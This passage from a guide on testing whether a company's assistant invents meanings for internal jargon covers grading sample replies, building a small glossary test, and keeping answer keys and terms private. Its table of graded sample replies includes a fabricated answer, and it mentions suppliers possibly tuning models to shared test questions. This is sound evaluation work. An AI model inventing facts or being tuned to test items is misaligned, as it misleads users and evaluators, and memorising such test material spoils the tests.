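| "I don't know what KLR means." | Yes | No | Partial |
| "I found no definition of KLR in the files you can open. The pricing team scheduled the review and should know which forms you need." | Yes | Yes | Good |
| "What does KLR stand for? If you don't know, where did you see it?" | Yes | Yes | Good |
| "KLR isn't in the glossary, but these reviews usually require a risk register." | Yes | No | False answer |

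The last reply is the easiest to misgrade because it begins with an honest admission. Graders also need to check the next step it suggests, because if the assistant refers the employee to a department that had nothing to do with the review, it has invented a fact. The answer key should therefore list who or what could supply the term's meaning.

Testers should score the assistant's reason for abstaining separately, as in Muhamed and colleagues' study, because an employee would respond differently to "I found no definition", "I found two definitions" and "You don't have permission to open the glossary". A good abstention should also include what the assistant does know, such as the date of the review.

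Language models can do much of the grading, but they need supervision. When Muhamed and colleagues had models check altered test cases in the single-document set, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own cases and 82.1% of one another's. The grader should therefore be a different model from the one under test, and an employee should read a sample of the replies. The grader's instructions should also suit the kind of request. Itai and colleagues counted "500 MB" as wrong because the question asked for gigabytes, which makes sense for a report but would be too strict for a quick question from a colleague.

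### Building a small test from a company's own glossary

A company doesn't need thousands of questions to find serious problems. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 30 terms that staff actually ask about, with ten opaque codes, ten public acronyms that have private meanings and ten redefined words. A small open model can help to pick redefined words that are likely to mislead, as in Wu and Xiao's experiments.
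2. Write one question for each term whose answer changes with the meaning. "When is the next KLR review?" won't do, because a calendar can answer it.
3. Prepare the three versions of the records for each question, and add 30 control questions about ordinary terms.
4. Ask a colleague who knows the terms to check the answer key. Ask someone who doesn't know them to try the version without the definition. If that person can work out the answer, the question doesn't test what it should.
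5. Run the 120 questions on the assistant with its usual instructions and search tools, and grade the replies. At two minutes each, this takes four hours.

A test with 30 terms can reveal a common failure but may miss an occasional one. An assistant that invents a meaning 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 versions that omit the definition. Repeating the run shows how much the replies vary but doesn't make up for having few terms.

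The answer key must stay out of the files that the assistant searches, or the assistant may find the answers there. For the version without a definition, the tester needs to make a separate copy of the records and remove every passage that gives the meaning, including old emails that spell out "key lane renewal".

Running the test on an outside provider's model also reveals the terms to that provider. If the provider then trains on them, later results will be misleading because the meanings are no longer private. The company can require by contract that the provider neither keep the test nor train on it, or it can run the model on its own machines. The test should use invented codenames in place of truly secret names such as Heron.

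The tester can also disguise the whole test. KLR could become "QVN", with a new full name, throughout the documents. For an ordinary word that the company has redefined, the tester keeps the word and changes the company's definition. If the company calls an opportunity "qualified" after two customer meetings, the disguised version might require a signed budget instead. This protects the real vocabulary, and the company can make a new disguise for each round. The company first has to remove any real glossary from the assistant's standing instructions, because the two sets of definitions would conflict.

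The company could show the disguised test to suppliers and keep the real one for a final check. Artificial Analysis similarly has a public sample of questions and a private set. Across 86 models, it found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the two sets and an average difference of 0.2 points. A company with 30 terms can't expect such a close match. But if an assistant does very well on the shared test and badly on the real one, the supplier may have tuned it to the shared questions, or the disguise may have made them easier. Testing the assistant on a new disguised set that the supplier hasn't seen would help to tell which.
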